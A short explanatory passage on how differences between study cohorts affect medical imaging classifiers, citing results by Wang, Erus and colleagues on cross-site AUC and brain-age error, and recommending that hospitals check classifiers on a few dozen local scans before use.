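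Differences between studies can matter more than differences between racial groups. When Wang, Erus and colleagues trained a classifier on University of Pennsylvania data and tested it on an Australian cohort, the AUC was 0.886. Adding 10% of the Australian data, about 21 people, to the training set raised it to 0.993, whereas adding 10% of the Black data to the White data made no difference. The effect of study differences was larger in their models that estimate age from brain measurements. A model trained on people aged 42 to 61 was wrong by an average of 15.9 years in a study of women aged 64 to 79. Adding 10% of that study's data to the training set cut the error to 2.8 years.

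A hospital would therefore do well to test any classifier on a few dozen local scans with reliable diagnoses before using it, whatever method its developers used to make it fair. A few dozen scans are enough to catch a badly placed cut-off. Checking each racial group separately takes far more patients, and most hospitals would have to pool their results with others to get enough.
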